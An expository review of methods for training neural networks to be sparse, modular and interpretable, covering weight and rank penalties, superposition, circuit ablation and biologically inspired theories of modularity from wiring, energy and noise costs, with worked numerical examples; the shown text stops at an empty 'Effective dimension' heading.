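# Training neural networks to be modular, sparse and interpretable: the regularisers, the architectures and the evidence that they help

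## What sparsity, modularity and interpretability mean in a neural network

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units. A training procedure, rather than an engineer, sets the numbers that its behaviour depends on. A large network has billions of these numbers, so it can work well without anyone being able to explain how. Interpretability research tries to describe the inside of a network in terms that people understand. Most researchers analyse a network after it has been trained. Others change the training or the design to make the finished network easier to analyse, and *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 300 works, calls these methods "intrinsic". Intrinsic methods most often aim for sparsity, meaning few connections or few active units, and modularity, meaning a division into parts that work separately. Researchers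 hope that networks with fewer or better separated parts are easier to understand. "Sparse", "modular" and "interpretable" each have more than one meaning, so any test of that hope has to specify which meanings it uses.

### Weights, losses and penalties

A neuron takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and a constant (its bias), and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function. One common function, the ReLU, turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive totals unchanged. The output is the neuron's activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next. Each weight belongs to one connection, and the weights and biases are the network's parameters.

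Training begins with random parameters. A loss function scores the network's errors on a set of examples, and fewer errors give a lower score. The training program calculates how a small change in each parameter would alter the loss, moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many thousands of times. Because ordinary training rewards only accuracy, two networks with the same loss count as equally good even if one is far more tangled.

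A regulariser adds a second consideration:

total loss = task loss + λ × penalty

The penalty measures some property of the network, such as the sum of the sizes of all its weights, and λ sets how much that property counts. Suppose one set of weights has a task loss of 0.30 and a penalty of 20, and another has a task loss of 0.35 and a penalty of 5. With λ at 0.001 the totals are 0.320 and 0.355, so training favours the more accurate network. With λ at 0.01 they are 0.50 and 0.40, so training favours the smaller weights. λ therefore determines how much accuracy to give up for a lower penalty. Other penalties penalise long connections more heavily than short ones, or lower the network's effective dimension, which is the number of directions in weight space that the data determine.

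The most direct way to encourage sparsity would be to penalise the L0 norm, which is the number of nonzero weights. Gradient descent cannot minimise this number because its gradient is zero wherever it is defined. Moving a weight from 0.50 to 0.49, for example, doesn't change the count. Many researchers instead penalise the sum of the weights' absolute values, called the L1 norm. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) limit the number of nonzero weights directly by setting all but the largest in magnitude in each matrix to zero after every training step.

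An architectural prior acts before training, through the network's design. For example, an engineer can design a network to identify an object's colour and shape in two branches with no connections between them. Training cannot then add a link between the branches, even if it would lower the loss, whereas a penalty would discourage the link but still allow it. Räuker and colleagues call the branched design "hard" modularity and describe a "softer" form in which modules stay connected but compete for access to information. The method of Gao and colleagues lies somewhere between a prior and a penalty, since the researchers fix how many connections survive and training selects which ones. All these methods constrain a network's structure without specifying which concepts it learns. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, contrast them with concept bottleneck models,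 whose designers list the human concepts in advance and force every decision to pass through them.

Much of the recent evidence concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Each entry in the list is a channel. Every layer adds to the stream instead of replacing it, first from its attention heads and then from its MLP (multi-layer perceptron). An attention head moves information between tokens by computing how relevant each earlier token is to the current one and adding a weighted mixture of their contents to the current token's stream. The MLP works on one token at a time and contains the neurons that researchers usually try to label. LayerNorm comes before each of these steps. As *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based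 Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) defines it, LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the list, divides by its standard deviation, and then rescales and shifts each entry by learned amounts. This complicates any claim that two parts of a transformer are separate, because the mean and standard deviation depend on every channel. A change in one channel therefore slightly alters all the others, even where no weight links them.

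### Sparsity and modularity in six neurons

A small network might have four neurons in its first layer, A1 to A4, and two in its second, B1 and B2. Every A neuron connects to every B neuron, so it has eight weights.

If training leaves four of the eight weights at exactly zero, weight sparsity is 50% and the L0 norm is 4. Both figures are the same for every input. Activation sparsity is the share of neurons that output zero, and it varies with the input. If a picture of a red square makes A1 and B1 fire while the other four neurons output zero, activation sparsity on that picture is four in six, or about 67%. This can happen even when all eight weights are nonzero, and a network with half its weights at zero may still have all six neurons firing on every picture. In the sparsest models of Gao and colleagues, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, compared with 1 activation in 4. Engineers also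 use "sparse" for mixture-of-experts models, which run only some of their parameters on each input. Gao and colleagues class those models as dense because nearly all their weights are nonzero.

Now suppose the weights from A1 and A2 to B1, and from A3 and A4 to B2, each have size 1, and the other four each have size 0.1. The network has high structural modularity, because 4.0 of the total size of 4.4, or 91%, lies within two groups of neurons (A1, A2 and B1, and A3, A4 and B2). *A Review of Modularization Techniques in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) describes the idea in graph terms, as dense connections within each module and sparse ones between modules. Researchers can compute structural modularity from the weights alone, without running the network.

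Functional specialisation means that different groups of neurons do different jobs, and measuring it does require examples. Suppose the six neurons must report colour and shape, and a researcher switches off A1, A2 and B1. If the answers about colour go wrong while those about shape stay right, and switching off the other group has the opposite effect, the groups have specialised. But both groups might instead receive the whole picture and each work out half of the colour answer and half of the shape answer, with a later step combining the halves. The groups would then not have specialised, even though the weights are exactly as modular as before. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021) reports that trained networks can have a moderately high degree of structural modularity with almost no specialisation. Evidence that a regulariser has made the weights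 modular is therefore only weak evidence that it has made the groups specialise.

### Superposition

Even a well-defined group of neurons is hard to understand if no one can say what each neuron represents. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, offer an explanation of why labels so often fail. They trained a very small network to pass five features through two hidden units and recover them on the other side. A feature here is a property of the input, such as the presence of a dog's snout in a picture, though the experiment used artificial data. When the features were nearly always present, the network gave the two most important ones a direction each and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network represented four of them, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it represented all five, with their directions spread out like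 the corners of a pentagon. Superposition is this packing of more features than there are units. ("Sparse features" in this literature are features that rarely occur, which is a fact about the data and not about the weights.)

Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature active at strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 on each of its two neighbours and at about −0.81 on the two features further away. Elhage and colleagues call these false readings interference. A ReLU removes the negative readings, and a small negative bias can cancel the weak positive ones. Serious errors arise when several features are active together, which seldom happens if each is rare. The network thus stores three extra features but makes occasional errors.

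This arrangement causes more difficulty for a human reader. Each hidden unit carries a share of at least four of the five features, however the pentagon is rotated. A neuron that fires for several unrelated concepts is called polysemantic. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of one that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. The label "city names" will be wrong whenever a date activates the neuron, and a label that lists all four concepts doesn't show which one is present. That information is in the pattern across many neurons. Switching the neuron off may disturb every behaviour that depends on any of the four concepts, so it is an unreliable way to isolate one of them.

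Superposition has been demonstrated in toy models but is still a hypothesis about large ones. Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, citing work by Lecomte and colleagues in which neurons became polysemantic even though there were enough neurons for every feature. If the hypothesis is right, a dense network behaves like a noisy, compressed copy of a much larger sparse one, which is a reason to train a large sparse network directly. Gao and colleagues argue that training is less able to spread one concept across many places when each neuron can exchange information with only a few channels.

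### Circuits and ablation

A circuit is a subset of a network's nodes and edges that suffices for one behaviour, such as closing a quotation with the right kind of quotation mark. Some researchers treat a whole attention head as one node, while Gao and colleagues count a single MLP neuron that takes its input from one channel and adds its output to one channel as three nodes and two edges. Circuit sizes can therefore be compared across studies only if the studies define nodes and edges the same way.

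Researchers test a proposed circuit by ablation, which means overwriting a component's activation and checking whether the behaviour survives. Zero ablation replaces the activation with zero, and mean ablation replaces it with the component's average over many inputs. To see the difference, suppose that B1 adds the activations of A1 and A2, and that the network predicts a double quotation mark when the total is above 6. A1 outputs 2 if the text opened with a double mark and 0 if it opened with a single one, and the two cases are equally common. A2 outputs 5 on every input. Mean ablation of A2 therefore changes nothing, while zero ablation lowers the total to at most 2, so the network never predicts a double mark.

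| Intervention | Total after a double mark | Total after a single mark | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 5 | Right in both cases |
| A1 set to zero | 5 | 5 | Always single |
| A1 set to its average, 1 | 6 | 6 | Always single |
| A2 set to zero | 2 | 0 | Always single |
| A2 set to its average, 5 | 7 | 5 | Right in both cases |

Zero ablation and mean ablation both show that A1 is necessary, but they give different results for A2. Zero-ablating A2 breaks the behaviour because B1 relies on A2's constant output of 5. Mean ablation leaves that constant in place and shows that A2 carries no information about the text. With A2 fixed at its mean, A1 is sufficient to tell the cases apart.

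A part can be sufficient without being necessary. Suppose A2 is a copy of A1, so that both output 2 or 0, and the threshold is lowered to 2. Freezing A2 at its average of 1 leaves totals of 3 and 1, and the predictions stay right, so A1 is sufficient. Freezing A1 instead gives the same totals, so A1 isn't necessary. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports this kind of redundancy in a trained language model. Of 16 circuits with 20 neurons each, 14 reproduced at least 95% of the full model's probability for the target word when run alone. Removing the circuit cut that probability to a fifth or less in only 11 cases. So for some prompts, a small circuit explains one way the model can reach the target word but leaves out others.

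The value used to replace an ablated activation also affects the result. Ferrando and colleagues warn that zeros can push a model into states it never reaches in normal use, which makes the resulting damage hard to interpret. Resample ablation avoids this by using the activation from a run on a different input. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) reports that which circuit scores best depends in part on the ablation method. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) calls a circuit faithful if its performance comes close to the full model's. A stricter definition requires the circuit to work in the same way as the full model, which matching answers alone cannot establish.

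### Three measures of interpretability

Researchers who claim that a method makes networks more interpretable may have measured any of three things.

One measure of interpretability is the size of the circuit for a task. Gao and colleagues prune each model to the smallest circuit that reaches a fixed loss on each of 20 simple programming tasks, and average the number of edges across the tasks. Computing this measure requires no human judgement once the tasks exist.

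Interpretability can also mean that single units match human concepts. For vision networks, researchers often compare the image patches where a neuron fires with the patches that people have labelled with a concept. If a neuron fires on 100 patches, 120 patches show dogs, and 60 are in both sets, the overlap score is 60 out of 160, or 0.375. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the question from neurons to single weights. Its figures need careful reading because most weights in a sparse model are zero, and a zero weight is trivial to explain. The share of nonzero weights that have an explanation is more informative.

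The remaining measure is whether studying the network or an explanation of it helps people predict its answers, or find and correct its mistakes. This comes closest to the ordinary meaning of "understand", and it requires experiments with people.

Sparsity, modularity and interpretability do not always occur together. Nobody can label a circuit of two neurons if both are polysemantic, and a circuit of 5,000 neurons may be too large for a person to follow even if every neuron has a clear label. Räuker and colleagues cite a study in which pruning a network's weights did not make individual neurons more interpretable, even though sparser connections make groups of neurons simpler to analyse. Gao and colleagues describe circuit size as only a proxy for interpretability, and one of their own experiments supports this. Models with fewer nonzero weights had smaller circuits, but it was generally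 harder to replace their neurons' activations with on-or-off values without hurting performance. A reader of these smaller circuits has fewer neurons to explain, but has to account for how strongly each one fires as well as when.

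## Theory from biology: why costs on wiring, energy and noise could produce modules

Brains have regions and groups of cells with distinct jobs, although nobody designed them to be easy to read. If researchers knew what pressure produced that division, they could apply it when training artificial networks. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, conjecture that brains are modular because they lack a symmetry found in ordinary artificial networks. Swapping two neurons in the same layer of such a network, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the function it computes, so the task loss stays the same. The L1 norm also stays the same, because it sums the same numbers in a different order. In a brain, the swap would make some connections longer and others shorter, and longer nerve fibres use more energy and space and delay signals more. Liu and colleagues'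 method, brain-inspired modular training, breaks the symmetry by penalising long connections.

Permutation symmetry alone cannot explain why artificial networks are tangled. Reordering the neurons doesn't change which ones are tightly linked, so a perfectly modular network can have this symmetry too. Modules have to come from a cost that is higher for a tangled network than for a separated one, and that cost need not involve distance.

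### Short connections and changing goals

In 1992, Jacobs and Jordan trained simulated networks with a bias toward short connections. *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (Clune, Mouret and Lipson, 2013) reports that this bias made the networks more modular. But Bullinaria did not find the effect with other learning algorithms in 2001, so the early evidence for the wiring theory depended on how the networks learned as well as on the bias toward short connections.

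Kashtan and Alon proposed in 2005 that modules could evolve because of changing goals, a cause unrelated to wiring. In their simulations the goal kept changing, but each new goal combined the same sub-problems. For example, a network might have to report whether both sides of an image contain an object, and later whether either side does. If it has a separate detector for each side, only the step that combines their outputs needs to change. Networks with such goals evolved to be modular and quick to adapt, while those with a fixed goal evolved to be neither. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) uses a model simple enough to solve with equations to explain why modules emerge so quickly under these goals and why evolution speeds up.

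This cause works only under certain conditions. Clune and colleagues found that the effect weakens when the goal changes too slowly, and noted that nobody knows how many natural environments change in this modular way. In the gene-network simulations of *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks*, alternating targets did not increase modularity under any combination of parameters. The kind of mutation also matters. In *Mutation Rules and the Evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems*, Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues (2013) found that when mutations add random numbers to the connection strengths, neither sparseness nor modularity evolves except in special situations. Gradient descent also changes weights by addition, though it calculates the amounts instead of drawing them at random. A method that works in simulated evolution is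 therefore worth trying in training, but it may not work there.

### Evolution under a connection cost

Clune and colleagues tested whether a cost on connections could produce modules when the goal never changes. Their networks had eight inputs, which they described as a small retina with four pixels on each side. Certain patterns on each side counted as an object, and the network had to determine whether both sides contained one. Each network was tested on all 256 possible patterns. In each generation of 1,000 networks, the better ones left more copies, with random changes to their connections, weights and thresholds. The researchers ran 25,000 generations 50 times with selection for accuracy alone, and 50 times with selection for low wiring cost as well. The cost was the sum of the squared lengths of all connections, and it counted in only a quarter of the comparisons between networks,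 so accuracy remained the main goal.

| Median result, unless stated otherwise | Accuracy alone | Accuracy and wiring cost |
|---|---|---|
| Modularity score Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Runs in which the two sides' inputs fell in different modules | 0% | 56% |
| Share of patterns answered correctly | 98% | 100% |
| Generations needed to adapt from "both sides" to "either side" | 65 | 3 |

Q measures modularity by comparing the number of connections inside modules with the number expected in a random network of the same size. To see why the cost raised Q, the researchers searched for the most accurate network at each combination of cost and modularity. They found networks with perfect accuracy at almost every combination, including many with low modularity and high cost. Selection for accuracy alone therefore doesn't push a population away from low modularity. Among the lowest-cost accurate networks,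 however, lower cost went with higher modularity.

The cost did not have to depend on distance, since modularity rose in much the same way when the cost was simply the number of connections. That number has the full permutation symmetry that Liu and colleagues blame for tangled networks. The length-based cost largely keeps this symmetry too, because Clune and colleagues fixed only the positions of the inputs and outputs and placed the hidden neurons wherever the wiring would be shortest. Making random mutations ten times as likely to remove a connection as to add one did not make the networks sparser or more modular.

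In a follow-up, *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy*, Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015) found that a connection cost also leads to hierarchy, meaning modules built out of smaller modules. Without the cost, networks did not become hierarchical even when the task was hierarchical.

These networks were tiny, with at most 129 weights and thresholds, and the retina task splits into two halves. Even so, in 44% of the runs with a wiring cost, the best division of the network did not separate the left inputs from the right. Clune and colleagues also tried a task that cannot be split, reporting whether any four pixels were on. The wiring cost raised modularity on that task too, but by less. So a network can have a high Q because modular wiring reduces the wiring cost, even if the task has no separate parts.

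### Nonnegative activity and the cost of energy

Firing uses energy, and a neuron cannot fire at a negative rate. In *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) show that in a linear network these two constraints together can make each neuron respond to a single factor behind the data, such as an object's colour or position.

Suppose that two factors, e1 and e2, vary independently and evenly between −1 and 1, and that two neurons have to carry them. Each neuron could carry one factor, or the neurons could carry two mixtures, such as 0.8e1 − 0.6e2 and 0.6e1 + 0.8e2. Mixing loses no information, since a later layer can undo it. But to keep its activity from going below zero, each neuron needs a constant offset as large as its most negative value. That offset is 1 for a neuron with one factor. It rises to 1.4 for a mixed neuron, because the worst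 values of both factors sometimes occur together. If energy is the average squared activity, summed over the neurons, the separated code uses 2.67 and the mixed code 4.59.

The general formula for the energy of such a code has two parts. One depends only on how much the neurons' activity varies in total. The other sums, over all neurons, the products of the sizes of each neuron's weights on different factors, and it is zero only if no neuron has weights on more than one factor. The proof assumes that the factors are independent, have the same variance and range symmetrically around zero. It also holds the total variation of activity fixed, since otherwise the code using the least energy would have no activity. A second theorem covers networks that receive only certain linear mixtures of the factors and have to reproduce those mixtures.

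The experiments fit the theory. Whittington and colleagues trained small linear networks on mixtures of six independent factors, penalising activity and weights and preventing negative activity. The networks developed a separate sub-network for each factor, but removing either penalty or the constraint on negative activity left the factors mixed. Sparsity penalties did not separate the factors. When the researchers cubed the inputs, so that a deep network had to do nonlinear processing first, the factors stayed mixed in the early layers and separated in the later ones.

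A correction to the paper restricts its second theorem to neurons whose activity is a linear function of the factors. Jacob Zavatone-Veth found an error in the published proof, and the theorem is false without this restriction. The corrected version gives a counterexample with four neurons. One fires in proportion to e1 + e2 when that sum is positive, another when it is negative, and the other two do the same for e1 − e2. No neuron needs an offset, because each falls silent instead of going below zero. Every neuron depends on both factors, yet the code uses half the energy of the best linear one. Four neurons could encode e1 and e2 separately in the same way for the same energy, so in this case energy gives no reason to prefer separation. A ReLU produces this kind of response, so the theorem does not cover ReLU networks in general, and the evidence for those is experimental.

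### Why the range of the inputs matters

Independent factors are rare outside simulations. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) replaces independence with a much weaker condition. The factors' ranges need to be independent, meaning that the extremes of one can occur with the extremes of the other. Correlation between the factors matters less. The neuron that carries 0.8e1 − 0.6e2 needs an offset of 1.4 only if the data include a case where e1 is at its lowest and e2 at its highest. If such extreme combinations never occur, the neuron's lowest value might be −0.9, and an offset of 0.9 would be enough. Its square, 0.81, is less than the 1.00 that two separate neurons would need (0.8² + 0.6²), so mixing the factors would use less energy.

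For two variables s1 and s2, measured from their averages, the exact condition for a separated code is that every pair of nonzero weights w1 and w2 satisfies:

(lowest value of w1s1 + w2s2)² + 2w1w2 × (average of s1s2) > (w1 × lowest s1)² + (w2 × lowest s2)²

(If a variable's lowest value is further from zero than its highest, its sign has to be reversed first.) If a single pair of weights breaks the inequality, the best code at least partly mixes the variables. The condition does not depend on the strength of the weight penalty. Dorrell and colleagues built a dataset in which removing one point changed the best code from separated to mixed.

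Their proof covers linear networks that reproduce the variables perfectly, but the pattern also held in nonlinear networks. In one task, a network saw an image with one lit pixel and had to report which region the pixel was in and its position within that region. Leaving out extreme combinations of the two answers made the network's code mix them heavily. Leaving out a whole diagonal of combinations did not, and neither did correlating the answers while keeping every extreme combination. The requirement of perfect reproduction matters for very rare cases, because a network that is allowed small errors ignores them.

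The same idea accounts for two sets of recordings from rats that seemed to conflict. Grid cells are neurons that fire at regularly spaced positions as an animal moves. In 2019, Butler and colleagues reported that rewards rotated the cells' pattern but left it purely spatial, whereas Boccara and colleagues found that the pattern warped toward the rewards. Reward and position were correlated in both experiments, but only Butler's allowed every combination of the two. In Boccara's, the possible reward sites stayed fixed for the day, so some combinations never occurred. Dorrell and colleagues trained networks to track both variables across many simulated rooms. The networks kept separate cells for position and reward unless every room had fixed rewards, in which case the cells became mixed.

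### Noise that grows with activity

Biological neurons are also noisy, and the noise tends to grow with their activity. *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity* reports that, in gene networks, random disturbances to the starting state strengthen modularity that has other causes. Some links between modules do damage only when the network is disturbed, so disturbances can expose them. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (Qian, Liang and Fiete, 2025) applies a related idea to artificial networks trained by gradient descent.

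Researchers trained a network with three hidden layers of 32 neurons to compute four unrelated functions, each of a different input. During training they added random noise to every hidden neuron, with a variance proportional to the neuron's activity raised to a power α. When α is 0, the variance is the same for all neurons (additive noise). When α is 1, the variance is proportional to activity, as in a Poisson process. When α is 2, the standard deviation is proportional to activity (multiplicative noise). The researchers counted modules by grouping neurons in each layer that had similar incoming connections. Poisson and multiplicative noise produced four clear groups, one per function. Networks trained with additive noise or no noise did not form these groups.

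The reason lies in how noise reaches the output. In a network with one hidden layer, a neuron's noise adds to the squared error in proportion to its noise variance times the sum of its squared outgoing weights. Suppose a linear network passes two inputs on to two outputs through two neurons, and one input is 1 while the other is 0. In the separated arrangement one neuron has activity 1 and the other 0. In a mixed arrangement both can have an activity of about 0.71, with outgoing weights that undo the mixing. In units of the basic noise variance, the added error is:

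| Noise | Separated | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Additive (α = 0) | 2 | 2 |
| Poisson (α = 1) | 1 | 1.41 |
| Multiplicative (α = 2) | 1 | 1 |

Additive noise is equivalent to a penalty on the sum of the squared weights (an L2 penalty). Rotating a layer's signals into mixtures of one another, as in the example with 0.8 and 0.6, leaves this penalty unchanged, so it does not discourage mixing. This rotation symmetry explains tangled networks better than the permutation symmetry does. Poisson noise breaks the rotation symmetry, and it produced modules when Qian and colleagues trained a linear network with one nonzero input at a time.

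Multiplicative noise does not penalise mixing in a linear network, and it produced no modules there. It needs a nonlinearity such as the ReLU to produce them, and Qian and colleagues give only a rough analysis of why. A possible reason, based on the energy theory, is that a mixed neuron that has to stay above zero needs a larger offset, which raises its activity and therefore its multiplicative noise.

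Noise also slows training and makes the network less accurate, so the researchers turned its effect into an ordinary penalty:

penalty = sum over all connections of (weight)² × (size of the sending neuron's activity)^α

For a deep network, the combined penalty only approximates the effect of noise, because it adds up the error that noise causes from each layer to the next and ignores how that error travels further. Training with this penalty produced modules even without noise. An L2 penalty on the weights alone produced none, while a penalty on activity alone produced modules but left some neurons permanently silent. The combined penalty avoids this problem because it barely affects a neuron whose outgoing weights are small, so the neuron can become active again. Modules were weaker with tanh or sigmoid activation functions, which level off for large inputs, than with a ReLU. Dropout, which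 switches off neurons at random during training, also produced modules, as expected from noise whose variance grows with the square of activity.

Qian and colleagues then made the task harder by mixing two of the four signals. When the task mixed them before applying the functions, the network did so in its first layer and kept four separate streams afterwards; when the mixing came after the functions, the streams stayed separate until the last layer. The modules also made networks more robust to noise. A network without modules may give the right answer because the effects of irrelevant inputs cancel exactly, and noise disrupts this. With enough training data, networks with the new penalty made smaller errors under noise than networks with an L2 penalty, and the advantage appeared as the modules formed.

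The amount of data is the main practical obstacle. To separate the functions, training has to establish that output 1 does not depend on inputs 2, 3 and 4. That takes several examples close enough together for the functions to be almost straight lines between them. With D inputs, the number of examples needed is roughly:

βD × (L / Δx)^D

Here L is the width of each input's range, Δx is the width of a neighbourhood in which the functions are almost straight, and β is a factor above 1 that allows for the remaining curvature. If L is five times Δx, four inputs need about 2,500β examples and eight need about 3.1 million β. The experiments showed the same exponential growth. If the designer had already separated the inputs, the network could learn from about as many examples as one function requires. Qian and colleagues suggest that evolution slowly found this separation for animals, which then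 grow modular circuits early in development. An engineer who uses the penalty to find unknown modules in a task with many variables does not have that advantage.

### Whether cheap modules are understandable modules

Clune and colleagues write that functional modularity makes evolved networks "easier to understand", but they did not measure understanding. In all these studies the researchers first chose the variables, such as the two halves of a retina or four functions, and then checked whether the modules matched them. The matches show that a cost can produce modules that correspond to variables already in the task, but not whether a person would use those variables to describe an unfamiliar network.

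Ordinary concepts often fail the range condition. Suppose a third of a set of pictures show dogs, a third show other animals and a third show no animal, and the network has to keep track of "dog" and "animal". No picture shows a dog that is not an animal, so one extreme combination is missing. The inequality of Dorrell and colleagues then fails for a neuron that responds to "animal" minus "dog", with −1/9 on the left and 2/9 on the right. The optimal code therefore mixes the two labels at least partly. But that neuron would fire for animals other than dogs, which is a concept people easily understand, so whether a neuron counts as mixed depends on the list of concepts the researcher starts with.

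Some neurons that look polysemantic in a trained network could be selective for something nobody has thought to label. Dorrell and colleagues trained a network to track three objects whose positions were correlated, and each neuron ended up following one object. When they analysed the neurons as if only two of the objects existed, the neurons that followed the third appeared to respond to a mixture of the other two.

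Correct wiring also does not determine what a module computes. Qian and colleagues built a network with a separate branch for each of two inputs and trained it on a bell-shaped function, using only points where the inputs had the same sign. In most runs, the network also gave the right answers where the signs differed, which fully connected networks could not do. In these runs, each branch computed the square of its input, up to scaling and a constant. But in about two or three runs out of 20, branches with the same wiring learned other functions that fitted the training data equally well but failed elsewhere.

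The theories also assume that a network has enough neurons to represent each variable or function separately. The proofs of Whittington and colleagues and Dorrell and colleagues require at least one neuron per variable, and Qian and colleagues used 32 neurons in each layer for four functions. Elhage and colleagues observed superposition when there were more features than neurons. If this is also true of large language models, a penalty on wiring, energy or noise might still divide their neurons into groups, but the features within each group would still have to share neurons.

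## How weight penalties reduce a network's effective dimension

Penalties on wiring, energy or noise depend on where neurons sit or how strongly they fire, but the regularisers most common in engineering depend only on the weights. Some set many weights to exactly zero. Others leave every weight nonzero but reduce the number of directions in weight space that affect the network's output. A network simplified in this second way can look as complicated as before until someone finds the right coordinates to describe it.

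### Shrinking weights and removing them

The L2 penalty is the sum of the squared weights. Its gradient is proportional to each weight, so in plain gradient descent it multiplies every weight by a number slightly below 1 at each step, which is why it is also called weight decay. The L1 penalty is the sum of the absolute values. Its gradient has the same size for every nonzero weight, so it moves each one toward zero by a fixed amount. For example, if there were no task loss, and each L2 step removed 5% of a weight while each L1 step removed 0.05, then after ten steps weights of 1.0 and 0.1 would shrink to 0.60 and 0.06 under L2, and to 0.50 and 0 under L1. When there is also a task loss, L1 keeps a weight at zero if moving it would lower the task loss by less than it would raise the penalty.

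Unlike the L2 norm, the L1 norm also depends on the axes along which the weights are measured. Rotating the weight vector (1, 0) by 45 degrees gives about (0.71, 0.71). Its L2 norm, or length, is still 1, but its L1 norm rises from 1 to 1.41. For a given length, the L1 norm is lowest when the vector lies along an axis, so that only one weight is nonzero. An L2 penalty doesn't favour a single weight over a mixture of the same length.

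In a toy model, strong weight decay reduced superposition by removing features. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, trained a model much like that of Elhage and colleagues, with 1,000 features and between 10 and 100 hidden units. With strong weight decay, it represented roughly as many features as it had hidden units. With a push towards a fixed length for each feature's weights instead, it represented nearly all the features, with overlaps, and made smaller errors. Even the features that remain under weight decay need not match individual neurons. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) points out that neurons stay polysemantic when the features' directions are at right angles to each other but do not line up with the neurons. L1 regularisation does not guarantee a match either. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) lists sparse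 regularisation among the causes of the polysemantic neurons that Lecomte and colleagues observed.

### Gates that make an L0 penalty trainable

L1 removes weights by shrinking them, so it also shrinks the weights it keeps. The L0 penalty is proportional to the number of nonzero weights, whatever their size, so it doesn't shrink the ones that remain. *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization* (Louizos, Welling and Kingma, 2017) replaces this number with its expected value, which gradient descent can minimise. Each weight is multiplied by a random gate, and a gate of 0 removes the weight. The expected number of nonzero weights is the sum of the probabilities that the gates are nonzero, which changes smoothly as training adjusts those probabilities.

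A gate that was only ever 0 or 1 would still block the gradient of the task loss. Louizos and colleagues therefore give each gate an adjustable number, a, and let the gate take values in between. On each training pass the program draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and computes:

s = sigmoid((log u − log(1 − u) + a) / β)

gate = 1.2 × s − 0.1, cut off at 0 and 1

The sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and a small β makes s gather near the two ends. Since 1.2 × s − 0.1 runs from −0.1 to 1.1, the cut-offs often produce a gate of exactly 0 or exactly 1, while the values in between provide a gradient. The probability that the gate is not zero is:

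sigmoid(a − β × log(0.1 / 1.1))

When β is 0.5, this probability is 77% if a is 0 and 14% if a is −3. The penalty is λ times the sum of these probabilities over all the weights. After training, the program drops the randomness and sets the gate to 1.2 × sigmoid(a) − 0.1, with the same cut-offs, so a weight whose a is −3 becomes exactly zero. Gao and colleagues' method doesn't need this penalty because it fixes the number of nonzero weights in advance.

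Zeros scattered across a network may leave every neuron in use. A group penalty instead removes whole sets of weights. Louizos and colleagues share one gate among all the weights that leave a neuron, so closing the gate removes the neuron. An older group penalty, the group lasso, adds up the L2 norms of the groups. For two weights of 1, the penalty is 1.41 if they are in the same group and 2 if they are in different groups, so it is lower when the nonzero weights are concentrated in a few groups.

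### Penalties on rank

A weight matrix can also be simple without containing any zeros. Every matrix is a sum of pieces, each of which detects one input pattern and produces one output pattern. The strength of a piece is its singular value, and the rank of the matrix is the number of pieces with nonzero strength. The nuclear norm is the sum of the singular values. Penalising it affects the singular values as an L1 penalty affects weights, so it tends to set the smallest ones to zero and reduce the rank.

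Andriianov, Veprikov and Beznosikov (2026), in *Spectral Weight Decay*, use the nuclear norm in place of ordinary weight decay. Ordinary decay multiplies all the singular values by the same factor, while their method subtracts roughly the same amount from each. In a language model with 257 million parameters, it cut the average effective rank by a factor of 2.17 compared with no decay, and the loss on held-out text rose by 1.10%. (Effective rank counts the pieces in a way that gives little weight to the faint ones.)

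The table below applies the penalties to two neurons with two outgoing weights each. The squared weights add up to 2 in every row, so the L2 penalty is the same for all four arrangements.

| Weights of the two neurons | L1 | L0 | Group lasso | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71) | 2.83 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, 0.71) | 2.83 | 4 | 2 | 1.41 |
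| (1, 1) and (0, 0) | 2 | 2 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

Rotating the first arrangement gives the second and raises only L1 and L0. The nuclear norm is low for the third arrangement, in which both neurons send the same mixture and no weight is zero. A low-rank matrix therefore passes on few patterns, but each pattern may involve every neuron.

Weight decay can act as a nuclear-norm penalty when a network multiplies two weight matrices together. Suppose two weights must have a product of 9. The L2 penalty, half the sum of their squares, is 9 if both weights are 3, but 41 if one is 9 and the other is 1. The lowest possible penalty for a given product is always its absolute value, so L2 on the two factors amounts to L1 on their product, and the equivalent for matrices is the nuclear norm. Attention heads multiply pairs of matrices in this way, for example to compute how relevant one token is to another.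 *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald, 2024) found that weight decay lowered the rank of these products, and that low rank can damage a language model's performance. The usual amount of decay may have little effect. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports that the default setting of 0.1 left the products close to full rank, while a setting of 1.0 roughly halved the rank of the one that computes relevance.

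### Effective dimension

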